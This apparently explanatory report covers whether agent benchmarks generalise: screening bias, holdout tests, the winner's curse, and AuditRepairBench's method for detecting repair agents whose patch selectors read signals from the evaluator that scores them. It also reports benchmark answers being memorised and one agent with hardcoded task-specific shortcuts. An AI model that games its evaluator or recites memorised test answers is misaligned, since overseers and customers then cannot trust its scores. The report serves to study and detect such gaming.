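# Later systems and community evaluators as tests of whether agent benchmarks generalise

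## What is being tested: benchmarks, evaluators and screening

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as repairing software, finding facts on the web or working through a company's paperwork, together with a procedure for scoring how well AI agents carry them out. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers use them to choose between products. Both uses assume that a result holds beyond the circumstances that produced it. But benchmark authors can only use the systems that exist at the time and must choose a way of scoring, so their findings may hold only for those systems and that scoring. One way to check is to run the unchanged benchmark on systems released later. Another is to let people outside the author team apply their own scoring methods.

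### The parts of an agent benchmark

A task is an instruction plus the starting state of an environment, such as a codebase or a database. The system is the AI agent being tested, which consists of a language model and its scaffold (or harness), the software that gives the model tools, manages its memory and runs its loop of actions. Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026) count the scaffold as part of the agent in *Messier*, a corpus of results from 30 agent benchmarks, because the same model can get quite different results in different scaffolds. Jarmak (2026) writes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that coding agents are nonetheless "commonly evaluated as models but deployed as systems".

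The run setup is the set of conditions under which a system attempts a task: scaffold, time limit, token budget (how much text the model may read and write), tools and hardware. The scaffold is in both definitions because an experimenter can treat it as part of the system being tested or as a condition to vary. Even conditions that seem minor can affect results. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, found an example in WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on cloned websites. WebArena's copy of Reddit limits how often a user may post, so an agent that attempts the posting tasks one after another is much more likely to fail them.

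The evaluator configuration is everything that turns an agent's output into a score: the tests or the judge model (a language model that grades), the judge's prompt, and the rule for combining verdicts. Changing only the combining rule can change a score greatly. On HarveyAI-Lab, a set of legal tasks with about 60 checks each, Krsteski and colleagues found that 0.17% of attempts succeeded if every check had to pass. With partial credit for each check passed, the same attempts averaged 29%.

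Averaging a system's scores over all tasks gives its benchmark score, and sorting the systems by that score gives the ranking, or leaderboard.

### One task from bug report to score

*SWE-bench* (2023) is a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects. One of its tasks, django-11099, comes from Django, a framework for building websites. In the bug report, *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, Grosse explains that Django was supposed to accept only letters, digits and a few symbols in usernames. The pattern that enforced this ended in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a newline at the end of a text, so a username ending in a newline got through. Grosse suggested replacing the pattern's opening and closing marks, `^` and `$`, with `\A` and `\Z`.

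The system under test receives this report and a copy of the code from before the fix. It can search and edit the files, but it has no access to the tests. It returns a patch, which is a list of changed lines. The scoring script then resets the code, adds the tests, applies the patch and runs the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, while others already pass and must keep passing. The task counts as solved only if all the tests pass.

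A later version of Django's tests, in Debian's *test_validators.py*, gives each username check a list of bad names, including one that ends in a newline, and requires an error for every one. Names such as "joe" and "René" must still pass. Django's developers changed only the end of the pattern, after confirming that `^` and `\A` behave alike in this case. A system that followed Grosse's suggestion exactly would write a different patch and still pass, because the tests check the code's behaviour rather than its wording. However, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that the script runs only the test files that the original fix modified, so a patch that breaks something elsewhere in Django can count as correct.

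### Comparing two rankings

Suppose someone swaps the evaluator configuration and the leaderboard comes out in a different order. A rank correlation measures how different. It is 1 when two orders are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Take five invented systems:

| System | Score, evaluator 1 | Rank | Score, evaluator 2 | Rank | Squared rank difference |
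|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 1 | 52 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 62 | 2 | 60 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 55 | 3 | 57 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 41 | 4 | 40 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 30 | 5 | 33 | 5 | 0 |

Spearman's rho uses the squared rank differences, which add up to 6. For *n* systems without ties, the formula is 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1)), which gives 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. Kendall's tau compares the order of each pair of systems under the two evaluators. Five systems make ten pairs. Eight keep the same order, and two are reversed because A has dropped below B and C, so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

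The two measures can rate the same changes differently. If the second evaluator had instead swapped A with B and D with E, two pairs would again have flipped and tau would still be 0.6, but rho would rise to 0.8. Rho decreases more for one long fall than for two short ones. A system's rank displacement is the number of places it moves, which is two for A in the table.

*AuditRepairBench* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a tau of 0.74 between two evaluators' rankings of sixty software-repair systems, which means that, ignoring ties, the evaluators ordered about 13% of pairs differently. A high coefficient is weak evidence of agreement when only a few systems are ranked. Of the 120 possible orders of five systems, 14 have a rho of 0.7 or more with any given order, so a random order would reach that level about one time in nine.

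A ranking can also stay almost the same when the scores change greatly. On HarveyAI-Lab, all-or-nothing and partial-credit scores rank the agents almost identically (rho = 0.975). This figure is based on five agents, and Krsteski and colleagues present it only as a description of their runs.

### Screening and the freeze

Few benchmarks keep every task their authors first collect. Screening means using a rule, fitted or chosen on a known pool, to decide which tasks to keep or which systems or runs to flag. Authors screen for quite different purposes.

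Benchmarks are commonly screened for difficulty, since a task that every system solves cannot separate them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, put 2,665 questions about everyday life in Taiwan to seven models and kept the 1,696 that at least one model got wrong. Which questions survive depends partly on the models used for screening. *DRBENCHER* (2026), a generator of research questions for agents, tested this by rerunning its difficulty filter with another model. Of the questions originally kept, 78.8% passed again, so about a fifth had been kept only because of the choice of the first model.

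Authors also screen to remove broken tasks, where a correct answer fails or a wrong one passes. Broken tasks are hard to tell apart from very hard ones. *ARCH-B* (2026) used four models to screen 2,200 candidate questions, and none of the four answered 147 of them correctly. The benchmark's authors treated these questions as possibly hard, ambiguous or invalid, and sent them to human reviewers along with the questions that only one or two models had answered correctly.

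Human review does not guarantee sound tasks either. OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, three engineers to each problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI later audited 138 of the 500 and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a sound patch that uses any other name fails. OpenAI chose the 138 because one of its models had not solved them consistently, so the percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark. Such a sample also tends to miss tasks whose tests are too lenient, since models pass those. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks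 in SWE-Bench Pro were broken too and withdrew the recommendation.

Screening can target systems instead of tasks. The rule in AuditRepairBench flags repair agents that choose among candidate patches using signals from the evaluator that will score them.

The meaning of a later result depends on which kind of screening it tests. Newer models will solve old questions more easily, so a difficulty label can become outdated without having been wrong. A test that requires a function name the task doesn't mention is faulty whatever system attempts it. But a rule that flags systems can work well on the agents used to tune it and fail on the next generation, and only new agents can reveal that failure.

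Any such test counts only if the benchmark is frozen first, meaning that the tasks, the screening rule, its thresholds and the scoring code do not change after a stated date. Without a freeze, authors could adjust a rule after seeing how new systems fare and then report that it had predicted the results. Hu and colleagues registered their thresholds in advance and published a hash of the protocol, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone edits the text. Huang and colleagues published a manifest dated 24 August 2026 that fixes their model pool and cut-off. But a partial freeze protects only the parts it covers. OpenTWBench's public leaderboard did not follow its stated scoring procedure until 14 October, and the correction changed 185 of the 215 published scores.

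### Four things to hold out

Holding something out means not using it in the building stage and then testing on it. In agent evaluation, four things can be held out, and holding out each one tests a different claim.

| Held out | Claim under test |
|---|---|
| Tasks | The system can do this kind of work, including tasks its developers had not seen |
| Systems | The benchmark's findings apply to systems that played no part in building it |
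| Run setups | The result survives a change of scaffold, budget, tools or hardware |
| Evaluators | The result survives a different way of scoring the same outputs |

Passing one of these tests is only weak evidence of passing the others. A ranking could hold for a new generation of agents but no longer hold when someone changes the judge.

Leaderboards contain many closely related systems, which makes it hard to hold one out cleanly. Johnson and Helm (2026), in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, try to predict a system's full score from a few of its attempts and the records of other systems. Removing only the target from those records leaves entries that use the same model or the same harness, so they repeat the test twice, once without any system from the target's model family and once without any that shares its harness. The same concern applies to a "new" agent that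 is last year's model in a new scaffold.

Who designed a replacement evaluator matters a lot. A community evaluator configuration is designed and contributed by people outside the author team. Outsiders also run author-templated evaluators, but they build them from a template the authors supplied, so these evaluators may carry over the authors' assumptions.

For agent benchmarks, the idea that a holdout has to fit the claim goes back to Kapoor and colleagues in July 2024. They argued that the more general the ability a benchmark is meant to measure, the more its held-out material should differ from what developers can train and tune on. A benchmark for one narrow kind of problem needs only new examples of that kind. A benchmark for a task such as booking flights needs examples from changed conditions, such as a redesigned airline website. A benchmark for web browsing in general needs entirely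 unseen tasks, and one for general-purpose agents needs unseen domains. Five of the 17 agent benchmarks they surveyed had a suitable holdout, even though a stated intention to create one was enough to count. Of the eight that aimed at a whole domain, one qualified.

Kapoor and colleagues' main case was STeP, an agent that then topped the WebArena leaderboard with 35.8%. Its developers had written in policies for WebArena's particular tasks. For example, to reach a user's profile on the Reddit clone, STeP added a fixed suffix to the web address, which works until the site changes its addresses. Kapoor and colleagues did not call this cheating, because the developers aimed to handle fixed tasks known in advance. But readers would be misled if they took 35.8% as a measure of how well the agent browses the web.

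The 2024 argument was about agents that overfit to benchmark tasks, but it extends to the benchmark itself. A claim that a ranking or screening rule holds for agents in general covers systems that have not been tested, and results on held-out tasks cannot support it.

### Two meanings of "temporal holdout"

Researchers use this phrase for two tests that are easy to confuse, because both involve something new.

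One kind of test uses tasks newer than the model's training data, to catch memorised answers. OpenAI found such memorisation on SWE-bench when it gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash only the identifier of the username task, django-11099, and asked for the text and the fix. The model produced details of the bug report and the corrected pattern, including the line numbers. If a model can do that, its success on the task doesn't show whether it could have found the bug. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) describes a live successor that sets the same kind of problem using more recent bug reports, which are less likely to be in a model's training data.

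In the other sense of "temporal holdout", which this report uses from here on, the systems are newer than the benchmark. The tasks stay fixed, and the test is whether the benchmark's difficulty levels, rankings or flags still hold for agents that did not exist at the freeze. OpenTWBench, which tests knowledge rather than agents, is a simple example. The models in its screening pool scored between 46.9% and 74.6% on the questions that survived screening. By 14 October, seven weeks after the freeze, the leaderboard held 108 models, of which 22 scored above that range and the best reached 91.6%. This is a loose version of the test, because the 108 include models released before the freeze as well as after it, and some of the high scorers may be older models that were never in the pool. A strict version would admit only systems released after the freeze.

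The two tests also conflict. A later system usually has later training data, so it is more likely to have been trained on a public benchmark's tasks and answers. When new systems do well on a frozen benchmark, some of the gain may come from memorisation.

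## Why screening can fit the systems it was built on

A new system can beat older ones on a frozen benchmark by memorising leaked answers, but it can also beat them because of how the tasks were chosen. If the benchmark's designers chose tasks by looking at how the older systems did, they may have picked tasks on which those systems were unlucky, or tasks that expose a weakness only those systems have. Either way, the older systems' scores are too low, and an equally able new system appears to be an improvement.

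### Selection on noise

An agent that fails a task once may pass it on the next attempt, so a single attempt is a poor guide to its pass rate, the share of attempts that would succeed if it tried the task many times. Suppose benchmark developers collect 1,000 candidate tasks, let three systems try each one once, and keep only the tasks that all three fail.

Suppose developers run three systems on 1,000 candidate tasks and keep only the tasks that all three fail. If every system has a 50% chance of passing each task, all three fail a given task with probability 0.5³, or one in eight, so about 125 tasks remain. These tasks are no harder than the 875 discarded ones, but the three systems score 0% on them because the tasks were selected for those failures. A fourth system of equal ability would score about 50%.

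If instead half the tasks have a pass rate of 10% for every system and the other half 90%, the average is still 50%. All three systems fail a hard task with probability 0.9³, or 72.9%, and an easy one with probability 0.1³, or 0.1%. About 365 tasks survive, nearly all of them hard. The three systems again score 0%, but the fourth scores only about 10%, because the surviving tasks are hard for it too.

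The pool scores 0% in both cases, so its score can't distinguish them, but testing a fresh system can. ARCH-B's 147 questions that none of four models answered correctly raise the same doubt. If each model had a 50% chance of answering each of the 2,200 candidates correctly, luck alone would leave about 138 unsolved. Real pass rates vary, so this doesn't show that the 147 were bad luck, but the count alone can't rule it out.

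Giving each system more attempts per task helps. If each of the three systems tries every task three times and the authors keep only tasks with nine failures, about two of the 1,000 coin-flip tasks remain, compared with 194 of the 500 hard ones. Rerunning the original systems on the kept tasks also reveals the problem, since they would score 50% on the coin-flip tasks and 10% on the hard ones.

### Selection on shared weaknesses

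Reruns don't help when the systems fail for the same reason every time. Suppose all three use the same language model, which always fails tasks that involve reading a chart and always passes the rest. If half of the 1,000 tasks involve charts, screening keeps those 500, and the three systems will score 0% on them in every rerun. An unrelated system with a 50% pass rate on both kinds of task would score 50%.

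| Why the three systems failed | Their score on the kept tasks | Their score on a rerun | Score of an unrelated system, equally able overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad luck | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Hard tasks | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| A weakness they share | 0% | 0% | 50% |

A newer system built on the same model could also score 0%, so testing for shared weaknesses requires systems that are both new and unrelated to the pool.

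Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, using language models that were much smaller than today's and were not agents. They studied adversarial filtering, which uses a model to remove easy examples from a test set. Two of their four datasets, MNLI and SNLI, test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. The other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, contain multiple-choice questions that require common sense. The researchers used each of 18 models in turn as the filter, then scored all 18 on the remaining examples.

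The filtering algorithm, AFLite, uses a filter model to turn each example into a list of numbers. In each round, it trains many simple classifiers on these lists, using random portions of the training data. If enough classifiers label a test example correctly, AFLite drops it as easy. It stops when there is little left to drop.

Filtering made the tests harder for nearly all models. Most scored between 80% and 90% on MNLI before filtering, and none scored above 45% after the strongest model was used as the filter. But the ranking depended on which model did the filtering, even among models unrelated to the filter. Strong filters changed the order substantially on MNLI and SNLI, while stronger models still tended to rank higher on the other two datasets. Models that shared a pretrained base with the filter never rose in the ranking and usually dropped several places, though the weakest were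 already too low to fall.

Phang and colleagues also suggest that luck could explain the changes in ranking. On the filtered versions of MNLI and SNLI, all the models scored between about 35% and 45%, close to chance, so a few lucky answers could move a model several places. That may account for much of the general instability, but it doesn't so easily explain why models related to the one used for filtering only fell in the rankings.

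Five people had labelled each MNLI and SNLI example, and the stronger the filter, the less they agreed about the examples that survived. Some of the "hard" examples may simply have been ambiguous or mislabelled. The researchers suggest that combining several different filter models could make filtering fairer to the models being tested, but they expect disputed examples to remain overrepresented, because every filter they tried favoured them. They advise authors not to judge a filtered dataset's difficulty by the score of the model that filtered it.

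*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical safety in Japanese, checks whether filtering inflated the safety scores of the five model families used in the filtering. It compares 15 models from those families with three models from other families, Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2. Without the Claude and GPT models, the remaining eight models from the filtering families averaged 5.96, slightly below the other three models' 6.17. This is only mildly reassuring, because the comparison leaves out seven of the 15 models, and model families differ in safety anyway, so three models from other families aren't enough to isolate the effect of filtering.

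Another approach builds fairness into the screening. *ArenaBencher* (2025), a method for updating benchmark questions with feedback from a pool of models, counts how many questions each model fails and gives an update a lower fairness score the more those counts differ. This would catch a set of questions that only one or two models fail, but not a weakness shared by the whole pool, because every model's count would rise together.

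### Fifteen screening rules compared

Few authors keep only the tasks that every system fails, and many keep a middle range and must decide how wide to make it. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, compared 15 options while developing their Dynamic Boundary Evaluation method. They had 500 candidate prompts in each of four categories: refusing harmful requests, answering harmless requests that look harmful, following instructions with constraints, and resisting pressure to agree with a falsehood (sycophancy). Nine models tried each prompt 40 times, which removes most of the noise in the worked example above.

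They then fitted a Rasch model, which places the models' abilities and the prompts' difficulties on a single scale. A model of ability θ passes a prompt of difficulty β with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − β)), which is 50% when θ = β.

One of the 15 options was to keep every prompt. Five kept prompts whose average pass rate fell inside a window, which ranged from 5–95% at the widest to 40–60% at the narrowest. Others used the estimated difficulty, the spread between models, or whether at least one model's pass rate fell inside a window. Every option had to pass several checks, including a holdout gate. Each result was one model's pass rate on one prompt. For the holdout gate, the researchers hid a random fifth of the results, refitted the Rasch model on the rest, and used it to predict the hidden ones. Perfect prediction scores 1, guessing 50% for every result scores 0, and any score below 0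 fails.

The narrowest window failed in three of the four categories. Wang and colleagues finally chose a rule that keeps a prompt if at least one of the nine models passes it between 20% and 80% of the time.

| Category | Prompts kept, 40–60% window | Holdout score | Prompts kept, chosen rule | Holdout score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 40 | −0.160 | 293 | 0.397 |
| Over-refusal | 64 | −0.182 | 299 | 0.578 |
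| Constrained instructions | 30 | −0.176 | 183 | 0.353 |
| Sycophancy | 113 | 0.470 | 416 | 0.405 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to the small number of prompts left, too few for the refitted model to beat a plain guess. That can't fully explain them, since the 30–70% window passed (barely, at 0.029) with 61 prompts on constrained instructions, while the 40–60% window failed with 64 on over-refusal. The design of the gate probably matters too, because once every remaining prompt has an average pass rate near 50%, a guess of 50% is more accurate and harder to beat. The unfiltered prompts scored between 0.58 and 0.83 on the same gate, but they failed a different check, because nobody can estimate the difficulty of a prompt that every model always passes or always fails.

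The holdout gate also doesn't test new systems, because it hides only individual results, and every model and prompt still appears in the remaining data. The researchers also removed one model at a time and refitted the difficulties, and no removed model's estimated ability moved by more than 0.082 on the Rasch scale. But they had already chosen the prompts using all nine models, so this check tests the difficulty estimates and not the screening.

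Wang and colleagues then tested five models from families outside the original nine. In seven of the 20 combinations of model and category, the new model's ability fell outside the range of the original nine. Falcon-H1R-7B fell outside it in all four categories. If the most cautious of the nine would refuse a harmful request half the time, the fitted scale implies that Falcon would refuse it about 93% of the time. Prompts that separate the original models well can therefore give little information about a model like Falcon, so the researchers generate new prompts near its level.

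### The winner's curse

When many candidates are compared on noisy data, the top one probably had some luck, so its score overstates how good it is. This bias, called the winner's curse, applies to choosing a screening rule as much as to choosing a system. On leaderboards, sorting systems by score inflates the leader's score, which is the opposite of the effect in the first worked example, where keeping failed tasks lowers the pool's scores.

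*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) simulates two models whose true pass rates are 50.0% and 50.5%. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, the winner's score averages 51.5%, which is higher than either model's true pass rate, and the worse model wins 43% of the time.

They estimate the size of the bias on real leaderboards by resampling tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, with 500 tasks and 173 systems, they draw 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and rank all the systems on that sample. They measure how far the winner's score on the sample exceeds its score on the full benchmark. They average this excess over 5,000 samples and multiply it by √(268/500), about 0.73, because a sample of 268 tasks is noisier than the full 500. They draw fewer than 500 tasks because ordinary resampling handles near-ties badly.

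Correcting for the bias lowers the two systems tied for first place on SWE-bench Verified from 79.2% to 78.3%. This 0.9-point correction is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025. The resampled rankings also show a leading group of 13 systems that the benchmark cannot reliably separate. Halving the bias takes about four times as many tasks. The largest correction among the 14 benchmarks examined was 3.9 points, on a LiveBench category with 50 tasks.

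To check the method, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks in half at random 200 times. They ranked the systems on one half and rescored the winner on the other, where its earlier luck gave it no advantage. On average across the 14 benchmarks, the winner's first-half score was off by 2.38 points before correction and 0.73 after. The uncorrected error is larger than it would be on a full leaderboard, because scores from half as many tasks are noisier.

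The correction can be too large when one system is clearly ahead. In a simulation with a 10-point gap between two models, the true bias was under 0.01 points, but the correction subtracted 0.18 points on average. The correction also accounts only for chance in which tasks the benchmark contains. It uses the systems' existing answers, so it ignores how much a rerun would change them, and it holds the set of systems fixed.

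### What cross-validation within the pool can repair

Cross-validation holds out some systems from the original pool, builds the screening rule on the others, tests it on the held-out systems, and repeats the process with a different group held out. Tasks have to be selected again in each round, because if authors choose them using the whole pool and hold out a system afterwards, that system's results have already influenced the choice.

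In the worked examples, this means keeping the tasks that two systems fail and testing the third on them. If the failures are due to luck, the third scores 50%, which exposes the problem without any new system. If the tasks are hard, it scores about 11%. If all three systems share a weakness, it scores 0%, and the test does not reveal the weakness. Holding out a whole model family at a time would reveal it, if the pool includes other families.

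A difference in ability between the models used to choose questions and the models tested later is harder to deal with. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, looked for small sets of questions that predict a model's score on a full benchmark. Their best method used 30 models to choose a tenth of the questions on each of seven datasets. Its typical error on other models from the same range was 1.9 points, compared with 3.5 for the average score on a random tenth. They then chose the questions using only models from the bottom half of the ranking and tested on the top 30%. The best method's error rose to 11.4 points, about three times the random tenth's error, which stayed close to its earlier level at 3.8.

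The one method that did slightly better than the random tenth of questions also drew its questions at random, and used the weaker models' results only to adjust the estimate. When Bowyer and colleagues held out whole model families instead, their own method generally remained the best. In their data, a jump in ability hurt the estimates more than an unfamiliar family did.

Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, ran similar tests on eight agent benchmarks, reselecting the tasks in every round. The table gives averages over several ways of choosing tasks. R² measures how well the chosen tasks predict an agent's full score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average score for every agent.

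| Agents held out | Rank correlation (rho) | R² |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| The next agent submitted, using only earlier ones to choose tasks | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| All agents that share a scaffold | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| A random fifth | 0.86 | 0.46 |

Rankings held up much better than scores. Age and scaffold can't explain all of the fall in R², because holding out a random fifth of the agents gave the lowest R². Most of these benchmarks have only 13 to 38 agents, so a fifth is just a handful, and removing it leaves less data to learn from.

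The choice of tasks also mattered. Keeping only the hardest tasks, which nearly every agent fails, gave a rho of 0.64 and an R² of −3.36. Keeping tasks with pass rates between 30% and 70% worked best, with a rho of 0.91. The same range failed Wang and colleagues' holdout gate on harmful requests and only just passed it on constrained instructions. These results are compatible because rho depends only on the order of the agents, while the gate checks predicted pass rates.

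Even the test on the next agent submitted is easier than the one a frozen benchmark would face, because Ndzomga chose the tasks again at each step, using every agent submitted so far, whereas a frozen benchmark keeps its original tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where 51 agents joined the original 50 over three and a half months, the chosen tasks became less useful as the agents changed, and did so fastest when ability jumped suddenly. Ndzomga recommends running the full benchmark occasionally and selecting new tasks if the rank correlation falls below 0.75.

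Holding out the strongest or most recent systems is a useful test, but it can't include a system more able than the best in the pool, or a kind of scaffold that nobody has built yet. Researchers can also see the held-out systems' results while choosing a rule and setting its thresholds, a limit that also applies to AuditRepairBench's internal validation. If they try several rules and report the one that cross-validates best, the winner's curse inflates that score too. Ndzomga's headline R² of 0.90 for agents held out one at a time, compared with the average of 0.74, comes from taking the best-performing method on each benchmark.

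## How AuditRepairBench screens agents for dependence on their evaluator

AuditRepairBench screens for evaluator coupling, which occurs when a code-repair agent chooses between possible fixes using signals from the evaluator that will score them. Such an agent's leaderboard rank can change when the organisers change the evaluator, even though its ability to fix bugs has not.

### How agents choose a patch

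Many repair agents write several patches for the same bug and use a selector to choose which one to submit. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2025) describes the agents on two SWE-bench leaderboards up to July 2025, and their selectors vary widely. Agentless ignores superficial differences between its patches and submits the most common one. Zencoder runs four agents in parallel and has a language model pick from their patches, while OpenHands uses a critic model trained for the purpose. Some selectors score each patch separately and others compare patches with one another. According to *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), scoring takes fewer model calls but, unlike comparing, needs a consistent scale.

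A good selector, which chooses among candidate patches, can greatly raise the share of tasks solved. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had one model write 16 patches for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Picking a patch at random solved 39.6% of the tasks, and picking a correct patch whenever there was one would have solved 65.6%. Their selector uses one language model to inspect the codebase and write a checklist, and another to grade each patch against it. The patches it picked solved 54.2% of the tasks.

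The selector had no access to the hidden tests that decided the final score, so it wasn't coupled to the evaluator. An agent would be coupled if it used a leaderboard's judge model to rank its candidate patches and submitted the top-ranked one. If the organisers then switched to another judge, the agent might submit different patches, or it might keep submitting patches that only the old judge ranked highly.

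It is unclear how common this coupling is. Hu and colleagues cite Martinez and Franch for context, but that survey describes how selectors work and doesn't establish that they read the final evaluator. Agents on SWE-bench can't see the tests that score them, so coupling is a more obvious risk when a judge model scores them.

### The opening case

Hu and colleagues start from the 60 repair systems mentioned earlier, which two evaluators ranked similarly, with a Kendall's tau of 0.74 between the rankings. They report seven swaps in the top three and treat these as seven systems. That count can't be quite right, because two top-three lists contain at most six different systems.

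Rankings can change in this way without coupling, because two evaluators may grade the same finished patches differently. That would reorder even agents that never consult an evaluator. To separate the two causes, Hu and colleagues checked what each selector reads, using code analysis and taint tracking, which tags the evaluator's outputs and follows them through the running program. For the seven systems, they recorded whether the selector read the evaluator's written reasons, verdicts, confidence values or scores for reordering candidates. They then blinded the selector by setting those inputs to zero and left the final evaluator unchanged.

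Four of the seven systems then moved 3.2 to 4.5 fewer places when the evaluator changed. The other three moved 0.6 to 1.1 fewer, so the signals contributed much less to their movement. Hu and colleagues count the first four as coupled, using a cut-off of three places. They examined the seven systems individually and ran no statistical test on the 60 as a group, so the result gives no estimate of how much leaderboard reordering comes from coupling.

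### The paired run

AuditRepairBench applies the same blinding to individual decisions by running each decision twice. In one sample record, SWE-agent 2.1, an open-source repair agent, has three candidate patches for a Django bug. The evaluator is GPT-4o with averaged scores. In the normal run, the selector sees the evaluator's output and picks the second patch. In the other run, the scores are set to zero and the written reasons are hidden, and the selector picks the first patch.

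Both runs use the same task, candidates, random seed and final evaluator, and are intended to differ only in what the selector can read. AuditRepairBench compares the winning patches rather than their scores, so it doesn't matter whether the evaluator is generous or strict.

Fixing the candidates matters because an agent that wrote new patches for the second run might choose differently just because it had different options. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) takes the same precaution when comparing selectors. It stores eight patches per task before any selector runs, so every selector chooses from the same eight.

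A changed winner is only a candidate case of coupling, because removing text from an agent's input can disturb it in other ways, such as by changing which tools it uses. Hu and colleagues measure side effects on tool use, the candidates, the agent's internal state and the meaning of its input. They also measure how faithfully the second run reproduces everything that should have stayed the same, and exclude the 1.2% of runs that score below 0.85. Side effects cause errors. The false-positive rate was 18% in the 4% of cases where the change in meaning exceeded 0.10 on their scale, compared with 4% in the other cases.

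### What the corpus contains

Each combination of conditions is a cell. The full design has 60 systems, 80 tasks, six families of evaluator, four random seeds and five interventions:

60 × 80 × 6 × 4 × 5 = 576,000 cells

Four of the interventions hide something from the selector: the evaluator's written reasons, its verdicts, its scores for reordering candidates, or evaluator output that the agent had stored in memory. The fifth is a control that changes nothing. Hu and colleagues registered all 576,000 cells but executed only 96,000, so the data cover one in six.

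The evaluators are three proprietary language models, two open-weight ones (whose parameters anyone can download) and one set of fixed rules, each with its own rubric and way of combining verdicts. Hu and colleagues chose the 60 systems to cover a range of pass rates on SWE-bench Verified as of 15 November 2025. The systems include 14 archived projects and 12 one-off releases, so the pool isn't limited to agents under active development.

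Only 20 of the 60 systems are fully instrumented. To qualify, a system must score at least 0.80 on hook completeness, which measures how much of the route from evaluator to selector the monitoring software can observe. Hu and colleagues can study the other 40 only through their external behaviour, and they exclude those systems from the main leaderboard.

On this measure, open-source agents that use tools average 0.95, agents with long-term memory 0.84, agents that work through graphical interfaces 0.58, and external black-box agents 0.49. The rate of false screening decisions rises from 5% for the open-source agents to 23% for the black-box agents. Many commercial agents hide their selectors, so AuditRepairBench is least reliable for some of the products that customers most need to compare. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and propose small software adapters that would expose more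 of an agent's workings.

### Four methods and one probability

A changed winner is evidence of coupling only if the intervention cut a path that the selector was using. AuditRepairBench uses four methods to estimate the probability that each intervention in each cell did so.

One detector is a small neural network that examines the selector's internal state. It uses the selector's attention to text from the evaluator, how strongly that text activates the model, and how much the next choice shifts when the text is masked. Hu and colleagues trained it on agents whose code they had altered, as described below. Attention was the most useful of the three measures, and removing it lowered the AUROC by 0.04. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen true case higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

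Another method, which needs no training, divides the amount of evaluator information that enters the selector by the amount available. If the evaluator supplied ten equally weighted features and the selector read four, the ratio would be 0.4. The ratio measures exposure, but a selector can read a signal without acting on it.

The counterfactual method measures more directly how much the selector uses parts of its input. It masks those parts and records how far the probabilities of the choices shift and how often the top choice changes.

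The last method extends human judgement. Annotators reviewed 280 cells, and a classifier trained on their decisions labels the rest.

Hu and colleagues combine the four scores by logistic regression, which adds them up with fitted weights and converts the total *z* into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−*z*). The regression also includes the system's hook completeness and the evaluator's family. Removing these two inputs lowers the AUROC only from 0.96 to 0.94, and the resulting leaderboard has a tau of 0.97 with the original. This matters because the regression could have used them as a shortcut, predicting from the kind of agent or evaluator involved without direct evidence of whether a path is blocked. The two inputs mainly improve calibration, which is how closely the predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. They reduce the average gap between the two from 3.2 to 1.8 percentage points.

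Each method on its own produces almost the same leaderboard as the combination, with taus of 0.92 to 0.95. This agreement is less reassuring than it would be if the four methods were independent. The neural network and the classifier trained on human decisions use the same 128-number summary of the selector's state, and the neural network's scores have correlations of 0.88 to 0.92 with those of the other three methods. Anything the monitoring software misses could cause errors in all four.

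### From changed winners to a score

The flip score of a cell combines these probabilities with the results of the paired runs:

flip score = (sum of the probabilities for interventions that changed the winner) / (sum of the probabilities for all interventions)

Suppose the five probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the first two interventions change the winner. The flip score is (0.9 + 0.8)/(0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 1.7/2.5 = 0.68. An intervention that probably blocked nothing has little weight, so an unexplained change of winner under the fifth intervention would add only 0.04 to the score.

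Scores of at least 0.9 are labelled "coupled" and scores of 0.1 or less "not coupled". Anything between is ambiguous, including the 0.68 here. If the third intervention had also changed the winner, the score would be 0.88, which is still ambiguous. If the third and fourth both had, it would be 0.96, enough for "coupled". For both kinds of agent on the main leaderboard, the middle half of the scores falls in the ambiguous range, with medians near 0.3.

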